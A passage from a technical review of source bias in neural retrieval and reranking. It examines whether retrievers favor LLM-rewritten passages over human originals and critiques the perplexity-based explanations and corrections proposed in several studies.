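In *Cocktail*, the same two types of reranker show a bias similar to that of the dense retrievers. Averaged over 16 datasets, Relative Δ at rank 1 is −32.9 for the MiniLM cross-encoder and −29.2 for monoT5, which corresponds to the machine version winning about 58% and 57% of the time. On the regenerated SciFact rewrites, MiniLM's figure shrank from −42.2 to −8.2 and monoT5's from −67.3 to −38.2, so the large early numbers depended partly on one set of rewrites.

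MiniLM favored machine text on 14 of the 16 datasets and monoT5 on 13. The clearest exception is HotpotQA, where both favored human text (+36.6 for MiniLM and +14.8 for monoT5). HotpotQA has 7,405 queries, so chance can't explain this result. BM25 also favored human text there (+51.0), so it may have left some rewrites out of the top 100, or the rerankers may have responded to the same word matches as BM25. Testing the rerankers on a frozen pool would distinguish these explanations.

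Dai and colleagues did try a second candidate pool, from the dense retriever DRAGON:

| First stage | Relative Δ before reranking | After MiniLM | After monoT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +22.0 | −32.9 | −29.2 |
| DRAGON | −36.0 | −36.5 | −33.7 |

They conclude that first-stage bias carries over into reranking and may grow there. But switching retrievers changed the first-stage preference by 58 points and the final preference by only 3.6 and 4.5 points, so on average these rerankers mostly replaced the first stage's preference with their own. An operator who replaces a biased retriever with a neutral one but keeps a biased reranker should expect little change at rank 1.

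### A test that found no clear preference

The main contrary result comes from *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, by Krisztian Balog, Donald Metzler and Zhen Qin of Google DeepMind. They sampled 4,000 query-passage pairs from DL19 and DL20, 500 from each dataset at each of four human-labeled relevance levels. They then used Gemini 1.5 Flash to rewrite the passages, with the same plain prompt as Dai and colleagues.

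RankT5, a reranker fine-tuned from an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, scored every original and every rewrite. For the vast majority of pairs the score barely changed, and the few larger changes went up about as often as down. (The paper also tests rerankers that work by prompting a language model, but only on the original passages. Its result on rewritten text is therefore not evidence about prompted rerankers.)

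Balog and colleagues also tested a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as a relevance judge. It gave slightly more low grades to the rewrites than to the originals. In a further check, it graded rankings they had built from the human labels, once with the original text and once with the rewrites. NDCG@10 was 0.883 for the originals and 0.868 for the rewrites on DL19, and 0.818 and 0.825 on DL20. Neither difference was significant.

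Several differences in design could explain why this study and *Cocktail* disagree.

The most important difference is probably the measurement. Balog and colleagues measured how much the scores changed but never ranked both versions in one list. A very small change can still decide which of two near-duplicates comes first. If score changes follow a bell curve and their average is a fifth of a standard deviation in the rewrite's favor, the rewrite wins 58% of pairs, about the average in *Cocktail*. A histogram of those changes would look almost symmetric around zero. Balog and colleagues report no average change, win rate or significance test for RankT5, so their results rule out a large preference but not one of this size. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models judged research ideas. Changing the writing style noticeably changed some judges' rankings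 but barely changed their average scores.

The 4,000 pairs are enough to estimate a win rate, even though they come from only 97 queries and so are far from independent. Anyone with the saved scores could compute the rate and a confidence interval in minutes.

The collection may matter too. On *Cocktail*'s main MS MARCO dataset (6,979 queries), monoT5 scored only −7.8, a machine win rate of about 52%. The near-absence of an effect for RankT5 on passages from the same source is less surprising compared with that score than with −67.3. But MiniLM scored −26.3 on the same dataset, so the collection can't be the whole explanation.

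Half of the sampled pairs also fall below the usual relevance threshold on DL19 and DL20. If rewriting mainly raises the scores of passages that answer the query, including these pairs would make the measured effect smaller.

The models differ as well. Gemini 1.5 Flash is newer than Llama 2 and may produce rewrites that affect rerankers less. RankT5 is about 50 times the size of the monoT5 model in *Cocktail* and is trained to compare whole lists of documents. It was still fine-tuned for relevance, so relevance fine-tuning may not make every reranker prefer machine text. Running RankT5, monoT5 and MiniLM on the same frozen pools, with rewrites from both generators, would show which differences matter.

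### Language models prompted to rerank

The most direct evidence on prompted rerankers comes from *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, which used 1,000 passages each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO. GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 rewrote the passages, then rated the human and machine versions from 1 to 5, one at a time. With one prompt, they rated the passage's quality. With another, they rated how suitable it was for answering the question, which is closer to what a reranker does.

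| Rater | Collection | Quality prompt: human minus GPT / Llama text | Suitability prompt: human minus GPT / Llama text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | −0.13 / −0.19 | −0.07 / −0.09 (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5 | MS MARCO | −0.13 / −0.20 | −0.02 / 0.00 (not significant) |
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | −0.21 / −0.24 | −0.44 / −0.56 |
| Llama 2 | MS MARCO | −0.32 / −0.37 | −0.16 / −0.23 |

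The title's claim holds for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama 2, which significantly favored machine text under both prompts. On Natural Questions, asking about suitability made Llama 2's preference stronger. A tester should therefore use the production system's exact prompt, since a small change to it can remove or double a preference.

Llama 2's preference wasn't mainly for its own writing. On Natural Questions, it rated GPT-3.5's text 0.44 points above the human text and its own text only 0.12 points above GPT-3.5's. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own text in earlier experiments on choices between human and machine writing. Using different models for rewriting and reranking therefore isn't guaranteed to prevent source bias.

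Both raters are several generations old. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested a newer one, GPT-5-nano, but not on matched pairs. They collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries and had GPT-5-nano combine some of them into new articles optimized for search. With ten articles added, half the pool was machine-written, but machine text took 76% of the top ten under GPT-5-nano and 68% under BM25. With 20 added, the shares were 80% and 81%. Yu and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano's share as consistently higher than BM25's, but it was slightly lower with 20 articles added.

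These figures can't establish source bias, because the new articles were also better. A language model judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the original pages, and the prompt had told the generator to include distinctive words from those pages. In a second experiment, GPT-5-nano wrote articles with deliberate factual errors. When reranking, it kept machine text almost entirely out of the top ten (under 0.1%, compared with 14% to 24% for BM25). So GPT-5-nano does not rank text highly just because a language model wrote it. Factual errors alone don't explain this result, since the judge had rated 38% of those articles correct.

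Listwise language-model rerankers are widely used, but no published study appears to have properly tested one for source bias by running it on matched human-written and machine-written documents in shuffled orders.

### Word overlap as a rival cue

A rewrite's rank can also change because it gained or lost words from the query. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested six rerankers, including GPT-4o. On DRUID, a collection of fact-checked claims with evidence from the web, all six agreed more closely with BM25's choice of top passage than with the human labels. GPT-4o ranked a correct passage first 73% of the time, compared with 66% for BM25. The gap was much wider on Natural Questions, at 85% to 46%.

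To find the hard cases, Hagström and colleagues take the BM25 score of the best-matching correct passage and subtract that of the best-matching wrong one. When the result is low, a wrong passage shares more words with the query, and the rerankers make more mistakes.

The same idea works within a matched pair. For each pair, the tester subtracts the human version's BM25 score from the rewrite's. A regression can then separate word overlap from source:

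$$\log\frac{P(\text{machine version wins})}{P(\text{human version wins})}=a+b\,\Delta\text{BM25}+c\,\Delta\text{length}$$

Each Δ is the rewrite's value minus the original's, and $a$ estimates the preference that remains when the two versions match the query's words equally well and have the same length. If $a$ is close to zero while the raw win rate is not, overlap or length probably accounts for the difference. The quality of the estimate depends on which cues are included, and the answer's position should be one of them if the rewrites changed it.

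Prompts also affect how much a reranker relies on word overlap. Adapting GPT-4o's prompt to fact-checking raised its accuracy on DRUID from 73% to 83% and made its results follow BM25 less closely.

### Relevance labels from a language model

Human labels are expensive, so many evaluations now use a language model to judge which documents are relevant. In a source-bias test, this can create or hide the bias being measured.

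Balog and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a language-model judge can overrate language-model rerankers. They compared rerankers with an artificial "perfect" ranking that sorts the candidates by their human labels. When scored with human labels on DL19, the perfect ranking had an NDCG@10 of 0.892 and the seven language-model rerankers had between 0.673 and 0.747. When scored with labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the perfect ranking fell to 0.864 and all seven rerankers beat it, with scores from 0.881 to 0.947. This is probably because rerankers and judges make some of the same mistakes. If both overrate a passage, the reranker puts it near the top and the judge's label raises the reranker's score.

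Other studies find the same circularity. Meng and colleagues used eight rerankers as judges and found that they rated their own rankings highest, followed by those of models from the same family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) used UMBRELA, a language-model judge, both to rerank submissions to a 2024 retrieval competition and to grade the results. The scores were well above the 0.68 to 0.72 that human labels gave.

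A matched-pair test avoids most of this problem by copying each human label to the rewrite. The problem returns when a tester asks a language model to relabel the rewrites or to label pages written from scratch. Suppose a reranker has no source bias and ranks each version first in 50 of 100 equally relevant pairs. If the model labels all the machine versions relevant but rejects one in ten human versions, the machine versions score 50 and the human versions 45, giving a Relative Δ of −10.5 that comes entirely from the labels.

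The opposite error, missing a real bias, is harder to spot. If the reranker and the judge both favor smooth prose, the judge will grade the machine versions as more relevant in the same pairs where the reranker put them first. A tester who controls for relevance using those grades will wrongly conclude that the machine versions ranked higher because they were more relevant.

Balog and colleagues found no such bias toward rewritten text in Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though it strongly favored language-model rerankers. They tested only one judge and one generator, so other judges need to be checked separately. The simplest check is to have the judge grade matched pairs of human and machine versions that people have already rated equally relevant in a blind review. If the judge's average grades differ between the two versions, its labels are unsuitable for this test. Choosing a judge from a different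 model family than the reranker and the generator reduces the risk of shared mistakes but doesn't remove it, so a sample of human labels is still necessary.

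## Whether retrievers reward predictable text

The most developed explanation of source bias is that language models write predictable text and neural retrievers give predictable text higher scores. Machine-written documents would then rank higher even when they answer the query no better. There is good evidence that machine-written text is more predictable, but much weaker evidence that retrievers favor it for that reason.

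### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads one token at a time and assigns each token a probability before seeing it. For a document $d$ with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$,

$$\text{PPL}(d)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick from 10 equally likely tokens.

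If a model gives the four words of "Passengers should carry cash", from the ferry rewrite, probabilities of 0.05, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.25, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is $0.001^{-1/4}$, or 5.6. If the sentence ended in "coins" instead, with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would more than double to 12.6, because one unexpected word has a large effect in a text this short.

Dai and colleagues, whose method Wang and colleagues follow, use the logarithm of this number and still call it perplexity. The logarithms for the two ferry sentences are 1.73 and 2.53. They also compute perplexity with BERT, which predicts each word from the words on both sides of it.

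Machine-written text has low perplexity because a language model generates text by repeatedly choosing among words to which it assigns high probability, and other language models tend to assign high probability to the same words. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity with Qwen3-8B, a model unrelated to the Llama 2 model that produced the rewrites. The rewrites had a lower average perplexity than the human texts in all 12 distinct *Cocktail* corpora. The averages were 11.1 for the rewrites and 15.0 for the human texts on MS MARCO, 17.8 and 31.1 on the finance collection FiQA-2018, and 6.7 and 7.8 on SciFact.

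Subject matter affects perplexity more than authorship does. By these figures, human-written SciFact abstracts are far more predictable than machine-written finance posts. Within a single collection, the perplexities of human and machine text overlap heavily, and on MS MARCO their averages differ by only about 0.27 standard deviations.

### An earlier account based on compression

Dai and colleagues first approached the question through text compression. They embedded the human and machine versions of SciFact, then measured the strength of each independent direction in the two sets of embeddings (its singular value). The machine-written versions had more of their strength in the leading directions and less in the tail. They interpreted this as more focused meaning with less noise, which should make the text easier to match to a query. They then found that the machine versions had lower perplexity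 under BERT and took this as further support.

Both findings describe differences between the texts, but they don't show whether those differences affect a retriever's scores. Wang and colleagues set out to test this.

### The temperature experiment

A language model's temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely words. At 0, the model always picks the most likely word. Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at six temperatures from 0 to 1, using the plain rewriting prompt. For each temperature, they compared the average perplexity of the rewrites with the average score ANCE gave them for queries they answer.

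Lower temperatures produced lower perplexity and higher scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on each of three datasets, and TAS-B and Contriever gave similar results.

In this design, one model wrote all the texts from one prompt, so a difference between human and machine authorship can't explain the change in scores, as it could with an ordinary matched pair.

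But temperature can also change a text's meaning. A model that picks unlikely words will sometimes pick wrong ones, and a retriever should score a rewrite lower if its meaning has drifted. For each dataset and temperature, raters compared 20 rewrites with their originals and judged at least 95% of them equally relevant. This suggests that large changes in meaning were rare, but it can't rule out small shifts that could reorder two near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues say such shifts are inevitable, so they used a regression meant to remove the influence of meaning.

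### What the two-stage regression estimates

In the causal graph by Wang and colleagues, meaning affects both relevance and perplexity. Small talk, for example, is easier to predict than a research paper. Simply comparing perplexities with scores would therefore mix the effect of perplexity with the effect of meaning. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues use authorship (human or AI) as an instrumental variable, which must change perplexity, have no connection to meaning, and affect the score only through perplexity.

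With $S_d=1$ for a machine-written document and 0 for a human-written one, the two stages are

$$P_d=\beta_1S_d+\tilde P_d,\qquad \hat R_{q,d}=\beta_2\hat P_d+\tilde R_{q,d}.$$

The first stage measures how much authorship changes the log perplexity $P_d$. The second relates the retriever's score $\hat R_{q,d}$ to the change predicted from authorship, $\hat P_d=\hat\beta_1S_d$. A negative second-stage coefficient $\beta_2$ is supposed to mean that higher perplexity lowers the score.

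Wang and colleagues estimated $\beta_2$ for six retrievers on three datasets. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level. (The first two retrievers are plain versions of BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned for search.)

| Retriever | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.32* | −1.69* | −2.44 |
| RoBERTa | −28.15* | +2.42 | −6.42* |
| ANCE | −0.52* | +0.09 | −0.23 |
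| TAS-B | −0.96* | −0.48* | −0.39 |
| Contriever | −0.02 | −0.05* | −0.02 |
| coCondenser | −0.69* | −0.32* | −0.26 |

Sixteen of the 18 estimates are negative, and 10 of those are significant. The retrievers score on different scales, so estimates can be compared only within a row.

The difficulty is that authorship has just two values. In that case the whole procedure reduces to one division:

$$\hat\beta_2=\frac{\text{average machine score}-\text{average human score}}{\text{average machine log perplexity}-\text{average human log perplexity}}$$

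The estimate's numerator is the retriever's average preference for machine text, and its denominator is negative whenever machine text is more predictable. In that case, any retriever that scores machine text higher on average will get a negative estimate, whatever the reason for the higher scores.

TAS-B on TREC-COVID shows how much this matters. For rewrites generated at temperature 0, the log perplexity gap is −0.41 and the estimate is −0.34, which implies that TAS-B scored the machine versions about 0.14 points higher. Here are four invented explanations of those 0.14 points:

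| True effect of one unit of log perplexity | Score gap from perplexity | Score gap from everything else | Total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 | −0.34 |
| −0.17 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.34 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.34 |
| +0.15 | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.34 |

Perplexity has no effect on the retriever's scores in the third row, and unpredictable text scores higher in the last, but the regression estimate is −0.34 in every row. The estimate equals the true effect only if authorship changes the score only through perplexity. Wang and colleagues state that authorship has this property but don't test it. The regression can't test it either, because a single instrument can't separate the effect of authorship through perplexity from its effect through anything else.

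Machine versions could score higher for other reasons, such as length, since they are also shorter in TREC-COVID. The 10 significant estimates are therefore evidence that these retrievers scored machine versions higher, which is source bias expressed in different units, but they don't identify its cause.

The estimates also vary more across datasets than the theory would suggest. The log perplexity gap is nearly the same on all three datasets (−0.44, −0.41 and −0.41), so if a retriever responded to perplexity in a fixed way, its row in the first table should be roughly constant. RoBERTa's estimates range from −28.15 to +2.42, much too widely to be noise, judging by the published p-values. On TREC-COVID, where its estimate is positive, RoBERTa still has a Relative Δ of −48 at rank 3. Part of the mismatch may arise because the regression averages over all relevant pairs, while Relative Δ covers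 only the top three results.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the regression for four temperatures and took the stable estimates as a sign that the result was robust. Multiplying the published coefficients recovers the score gaps. On SCIDOCS, the perplexity gap shrank from 0.41 to 0.38 as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.6. If perplexity caused all of RoBERTa's score gap, the score gap should have shrunk from 2.47 to about 2.29, but it was still 2.46. The score gap is nearly constant for all six retrievers, though, so Wang and colleagues may have reused one set of scores for every temperature. If they did, the constant gap is not evidence for or against the theory.

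### The theorem about gradients

According to Wang and colleagues, a retriever would respond to predictability because it starts out as a language model and keeps using much the same embeddings when it learns to match queries with answers. If language modeling and retrieval change those embeddings in similar ways, text that suits one task will also suit the other.

They formalize this with two losses. $\mathcal L_1$ is the language-modeling loss, which equals log perplexity, and $\mathcal L_2$ is the relevance score with its sign reversed. The theorem states that

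$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_2}{\partial d^{\text{emb}}}=K\odot\frac{\partial\mathcal L_1}{\partial d^{\text{emb}}},$$

where $d^{\text{emb}}$ is the document's token embeddings, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and every entry of $K$ is positive. Each side describes how a loss responds to a small change in the embeddings. If the theorem holds, a small change that makes the document more predictable also raises its relevance score.

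The proof needs three conditions:

- **Same direction.** After averaging over tokens, the embeddings of a query and a relevant document point in exactly the same direction.
- **Orthogonal weights.** The decoder, which turns embeddings into word predictions, has a weight matrix $W$ whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other ($WW^{T}=I$).
- **Intact decoder.** Fine-tuning for search leaves the encoder an exact inverse of the decoder.

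Wang and colleagues defend these as idealizations. Training pushes relevant documents toward their queries, and fine-tuning usually changes the encoder in small steps. They also attached BERT's original prediction layer to fine-tuned retrievers and found that it still predicted text fairly well.

Taken literally, however, the theorem's conditions rule out the effect it is meant to explain. If the decoder is an exact inverse, it recovers every word with certainty, so the human and machine versions of a text both have a perplexity of 1. If all relevant documents point in exactly the query's direction, a retriever that compares only directions, as many do, gives them all the same score. The reported check on the weights doesn't support the condition it tests, because the norm of $WW^{T}$ for BERT, as printed, is about 50 times the norm of its diagonal, and the two would be equal if the condition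 held.

The printed proof also appears to have a sign error. The derivative of the language-modeling loss with respect to the decoder's outputs is the predicted probabilities minus the actual words, because raising the probability of the correct word lowers the loss. The proof puts a minus sign in front of this difference. Without it, the remaining steps make $K$ negative, and the theorem implies that retrievers penalize predictable text.

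The underlying idea could still be right, since embeddings may carry information from one task to the other without meeting any of these conditions, but the theorem isn't independent support for it. The theorem also doesn't cover retrievers that use a single summary token instead of an average, or the many newer ones built on generative language models, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

The theory also predicts that retrievers that are better at language modeling should rank better and be more biased. Wang and colleagues found that retrievers with lower perplexity on the test documents did rank better, except for Contriever. But the pattern covers only six models, and a generally stronger model would probably do better at both language modeling and ranking anyway. BGE and E5, which are accurate but nearly neutral on average, don't fit the prediction about bias.

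### Checking individual pairs

Xion and Nejdl object that average perplexity doesn't show what happens within each pair, and that perplexity from plain BERT may not reflect what a fine-tuned retriever responds to. They attached BERT's prediction layer to each retriever's encoder to compute the perplexity of both versions of every relevant document. They count a pair as an agreement if the version with the lower perplexity also gets the higher relevance score. If perplexity decided every comparison, the agreement rate would be 100%.

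The rates for E5 and Contriever were near or below 50% at every training stage tested. On SciFact, Contriever's rate was 42.2% before fine-tuning on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterward. With about 300 pairs, only the first of these is significantly below 50%.

The 50% line is not quite the right baseline. After fine-tuning, Contriever put the machine version first in about 56% of the SciFact queries with a relevant top result. Suppose it prefers machine versions in 56% of all pairs and perplexity plays no part. If the machine version has the lower perplexity in nine pairs out of ten, agreement will be

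$$0.9\times0.56+0.1\times0.44=0.548,$$

or about 55%. If the machine version has the lower perplexity in only one pair out of ten, agreement will be about 45%. The published 46.1% is therefore what one would expect if perplexity has no influence and the retriever's own encoder usually finds the *human* version more predictable. Xion and Nejdl don't report how often that was the case.

The perplexity measurement may also be poor. BERT's prediction layer was trained on BERT's embeddings, and it may be less accurate on those from an encoder that has since changed. Random errors of this kind would pull agreement toward 50% even if perplexity mattered. The low rates are good evidence against a strong effect of perplexity as measured with the retriever's encoder, but weaker evidence against an effect of predictability in general.

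Huang and colleagues used far more data, about 57.6 million query-document pairs, and measured perplexity with a separate language model, Llama 3. They put the retrievers' scores for each query on a common scale and correlated them with perplexity. For the five retrievers trained on relevance labels, the correlations ran from −0.033 for ANCE to −0.021 for coCondenser. All are negative, as the perplexity theory predicts, and statistically significant, as almost any correlation would be with so many pairs. But even the strongest accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

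A rough calculation suggests that this is too little to produce the bias. On MS MARCO, the machine versions are 0.27 standard deviations lower in perplexity. With a correlation of −0.033, that predicts a score advantage of about 0.009 standard deviations. A machine version is about a quarter as far from its original as an unrelated document is, so the scores within a pair might typically differ by about 0.35 standard deviations. With an average advantage of 0.009, the machine version would score higher in about 51% of pairs. The five retrievers' measured preference on MS MARCO corresponds to roughly 62%.

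This estimate could be too low. Most of the 57.6 million pairs differ mainly in topic and relevance, which can hide a stronger effect among documents with the same content. A few texts with extremely high perplexity can also weaken a correlation.

### Can both sets of results be right?

The same retriever can show both a correlation below −0.8 and one of −0.03 because the temperature experiment compares averages over many documents. Averaging removes most of the variation between documents while keeping any shared trend. If temperature-driven changes in perplexity correlated at only −0.03 with individual scores, the averages over DL19's roughly 4,000 relevant pairs at each temperature could still correlate at about −0.9.

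So the temperature experiment is evidence of the effect's direction, but its large correlation doesn't mean the effect is large. The experiment is still the best evidence that predictability, or something that changes with it, has some influence on scores.

Averages can also suggest an effect that is absent within pairs. Suppose the machine version is more predictable in 90 of 100 pairs, and a retriever scores it higher in 60 because it is shorter. The machine versions then have lower average perplexity and probably higher average scores. But if those 60 pairs include 54 of the 90 where the machine version is more predictable and 6 of the 10 where it is less predictable, the rate is 60% in both groups, and perplexity makes no difference to which version scores higher.

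This points to a more direct test. For each pair, a tester can subtract the human version's score and log perplexity from the machine version's and fit

$$\Delta s=a+b\,\Delta P.$$

Here $b$ measures whether larger perplexity gaps go with larger score gaps, and $a$ is the preference that remains when both versions are equally predictable. If perplexity explains the whole bias, $a$ should be about zero. Interpreting $b$ would still require controls for length and wording, which can change along with perplexity. None of the three studies reports this regression, although all of them had the data for it.

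The rival explanation is that retrievers learn the preference from their training data, where relevant passages differ from irrelevant ones in several ways. Perplexity could then be one of many cues, or it could correlate with cues that matter more.

### Subtracting the perplexity effect

Wang and colleagues turned their estimate into a correction, which they call Causal Diagnosis and Correction. It takes the estimated effect of perplexity out of each document's score:

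$$\tilde R_{q,d}=\hat R_{q,d}-\hat\beta_2P_d.$$

Suppose $\hat\beta_2$ is −0.8 and the machine version scores 0.30 higher than the human version, with a log perplexity 0.44 lower. The correction raises the human version's score by 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.35 relative to the machine version's, so the human version now scores 0.05 higher.

The method needs no retraining. An operator can compute each document's perplexity in advance and store it with the embedding. Wang and colleagues estimated $\hat\beta_2$ from 128 training examples for DL19, then reordered the top 10 results on three collections. They repeated this with five random samples. Averaged over the six retrievers, the results at rank 3 were:

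| Collection | Relative Δ before | Relative Δ after | NDCG@3 before | NDCG@3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL19 | −28.5 | +6.6 | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| TREC-COVID | −54.1 | −24.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| SCIDOCS | −8.4 | +19.0 | 12.8 | 12.3 |

All 18 retriever-dataset combinations moved toward human text, usually with little loss of accuracy. The largest loss was for BERT on TREC-COVID, where its score fell from 53.72 to 45.88.

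On SCIDOCS the correction went too far. It moved ANCE from almost no preference (−1.57) to +26.26. BERT, RoBERTa and TAS-B also ended up with a larger imbalance than they started with, now in favor of human text. The estimates in the regression table explain ANCE's result. On DL19, $\hat\beta_2$ was −0.52, so a perplexity gap of 0.41 produces a correction of about 0.21 points, which is more than twice ANCE's actual score gap on SCIDOCS of about 0.09.

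Wang and colleagues also applied the DL19 estimates to SciFact rewrites from Llama 2, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral. The imbalance shrank in 19 of the 24 combinations of retriever and rewriting model. The five exceptions all involved BERT or coCondenser. With GPT-3.5's rewrites, for instance, BERT's imbalance went from −5.03 to +18.08.

Removing the bias by correcting for perplexity does not show that perplexity caused it. $\hat\beta_2$ is the average score gap divided by the average perplexity gap, so multiplying it by the average perplexity gap gives back the average score gap. On the examples used for the estimate, the correction therefore cancels the average preference, whatever caused it. The same method would work with any property that differs on average between human and machine text, such as length, or with the source label itself, which would mean adding a fixed bonus to every human-written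 document.

Results on new collections and generators are a better test because the cancellation is not automatic there. If perplexity had a stable effect, one estimate of it should work everywhere. The correction usually moves results in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. This is consistent with perplexity merely correlating with source bias to a varying degree, and also with it having a small true effect mixed with other effects.

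Huang and colleagues compared this correction with their own, which subtracts a typical difference between human and machine text from the embeddings and doesn't use perplexity. Across five retrievers and five datasets, the perplexity correction left 64.5% of the original bias and theirs left 51.2%, with theirs leaving less in 16 of the 25 retriever-dataset pairs. The comparison isn't independent, since they developed one of the two methods, and removing more of the bias doesn't prove that they have explained it better. But the results do show that an operator can reduce source bias without measuring perplexity.

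### Whether to push rankings toward human text

Wang and colleagues think reducing the preference protects authors' incentive to write, but that users may benefit from a rewrite that is more coherent and easier to read. They don't argue that search systems should always remove the preference. They present the correction mainly as a test of their theory and note that an operator can adjust its strength. Dai and colleagues leave open which policy is best for the wider web.

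Perplexity may also have a legitimate connection to relevance, since an incoherent page is hard to predict and often less useful. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that perplexity stops being a good guide once language models optimize for predictability, because human authors don't write with perplexity in mind. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They suggest, but didn't test, a threshold below which lower perplexity no longer affects relevance. This would let a retriever keep penalizing garbled text without rewarding unusually smooth text.

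The correction they did test has no threshold and doesn't take into account who wrote a document. It raises the scores of all documents with high perplexity, including pages full of typing errors and machine text generated at a high temperature. It also lowers the scores of people who write plainly. Perplexity is therefore an unreliable proxy for authorship for an operator who wants to support human authors, and a spammer could exploit the correction by generating text at a higher temperature.

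## How training on relevance labels produces the preference

The predictability of text seems to explain little of source bias, so the preference may come from what retrievers learn during relevance fine-tuning. Xion and Nejdl (ECIR 2026) and Huang and colleagues both argue that it does. Their main evidence comes from comparing the same retriever before and after that training.

### The same retriever before and after

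The tester takes a checkpoint that has never been trained on relevance labels, runs it on matched pairs, fine-tunes it on one labeled dataset, and runs it again on the same pairs. Flaws in the pairs, such as rewrites that are shorter than the originals, are present in both runs, so they can't explain a change between the runs unless training also made the retriever more sensitive to them.

Xion and Nejdl did this with Contriever, E5 and two versions of AugTriever, fine-tuning on MS MARCO. The table shows Relative Δ at rank 1 (negative means machine text ranks higher). The last two columns show the sum of the human and machine scores, which is roughly the percentage of queries with a relevant top result.

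| Retriever and collection | Relative Δ before | Relative Δ after | Relevant top result before | Relevant top result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | 50.4 | 55.0 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | 43.1 | 58.4 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | 25.6 | 23.0 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | 52.9 | 24.5 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | 46.0 | 9.7 |
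| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | 29.5 | 18.5 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | 47.4 | 9.3 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | 39.0 | 17.9 |

After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight results favor machine text, compared with four before. But three of the eight moved toward human text (E5 on SciFact and both AugTrievers on NQ320K), so the direction of change doesn't support Xion and Nejdl's claim that MS MARCO "consistently" shifts rankings toward machine text.

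A bigger problem is that accuracy fell, sometimes drastically, in all six cases where Xion and Nejdl did the fine-tuning themselves. Only Contriever improved, and its fine-tuned version was a public checkpoint. MS MARCO training normally makes a retriever more accurate, so something probably went wrong in these six runs, and their Relative Δ values come from retrievers too inaccurate to deploy.

The released version of E5 is a better comparison. Its developers fine-tuned it on a mixture that includes MS MARCO, and on NQ320K it finds a relevant top result for 61.2% of queries, up from 52.9% before fine-tuning. Its Relative Δ on that dataset falls from +51.0 to −29.4. Contriever's change on NQ320K is also much larger than chance would explain. Before fine-tuning, it ranked the human version first for about 1,840 queries and the machine version first for about 1,535. Afterward, the counts were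 about 2,030 and 2,545.

Huang and colleagues ran a larger version of the test. They fine-tuned Contriever, E5 and SimCSE on MS MARCO with the same settings, then compared ΔNDSR@5 on 14 *Cocktail* datasets. Averaging their published figures gives:

| Retriever | Mean ΔNDSR@5 before | Mean ΔNDSR@5 after | Datasets that moved toward machine text | Mean NDCG@5 before | Mean NDCG@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
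| Contriever | +0.019 | −0.066 | 11 of 14 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| E5 | −0.020 | −0.107 | 10 of 14 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| SimCSE | +0.167 | −0.089 | 13 of 14 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

All three retrievers became more accurate after training, so this test doesn't have the previous one's problem. Of the 42 results, 34 moved toward machine text. Before training, 16 favored machine text. Afterward, 38 did, three favored human text, and one showed no preference. Repeating the training with two other random seeds changed the average size of the preference very little.

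The eight results that moved toward human text all favored machine text before fine-tuning and still did afterward. Contriever on HotpotQA, for example, went from −0.273 to −0.004. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO therefore seems to replace whatever preference a retriever had with a moderate preference for machine text. The three means were 0.19 apart before training and 0.04 apart after it. The three exceptions in the smaller study also fit this pattern, since they all started with an extreme preference for machine text (−91 or beyond).

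Huang and colleagues "directly attribute" the shift to relevance fine-tuning. The evidence for this is good, but fine-tuning introduces new text, a new objective and new labels all at once. Finding out which of these matters requires varying the training data.

### Training on human and machine versions of the same passages

Xion and Nejdl also fine-tuned their four retrievers on SciFact and on NQ320K, once with the human-written passages and once with Llama 2's rewrites of them. They used the same settings for both. Each retriever was then tested on the mixed corpus of the collection that it had trained on, with these values of Relative Δ at rank 1:

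| Retriever | SciFact, human text | SciFact, machine text | NQ320K, human text | NQ320K, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | −16.5 | −57.1 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5 | −10.0 | −16.7 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | +17.1 | −24.5 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | −10.2 | −54.8 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

In all eight comparisons, models trained on machine text favored machine text more, or favored human text less, than models trained on the human originals. For Contriever on NQ320K, the machine version won about 26% of the decided queries after training on human text and 62% after training on machine rewrites.

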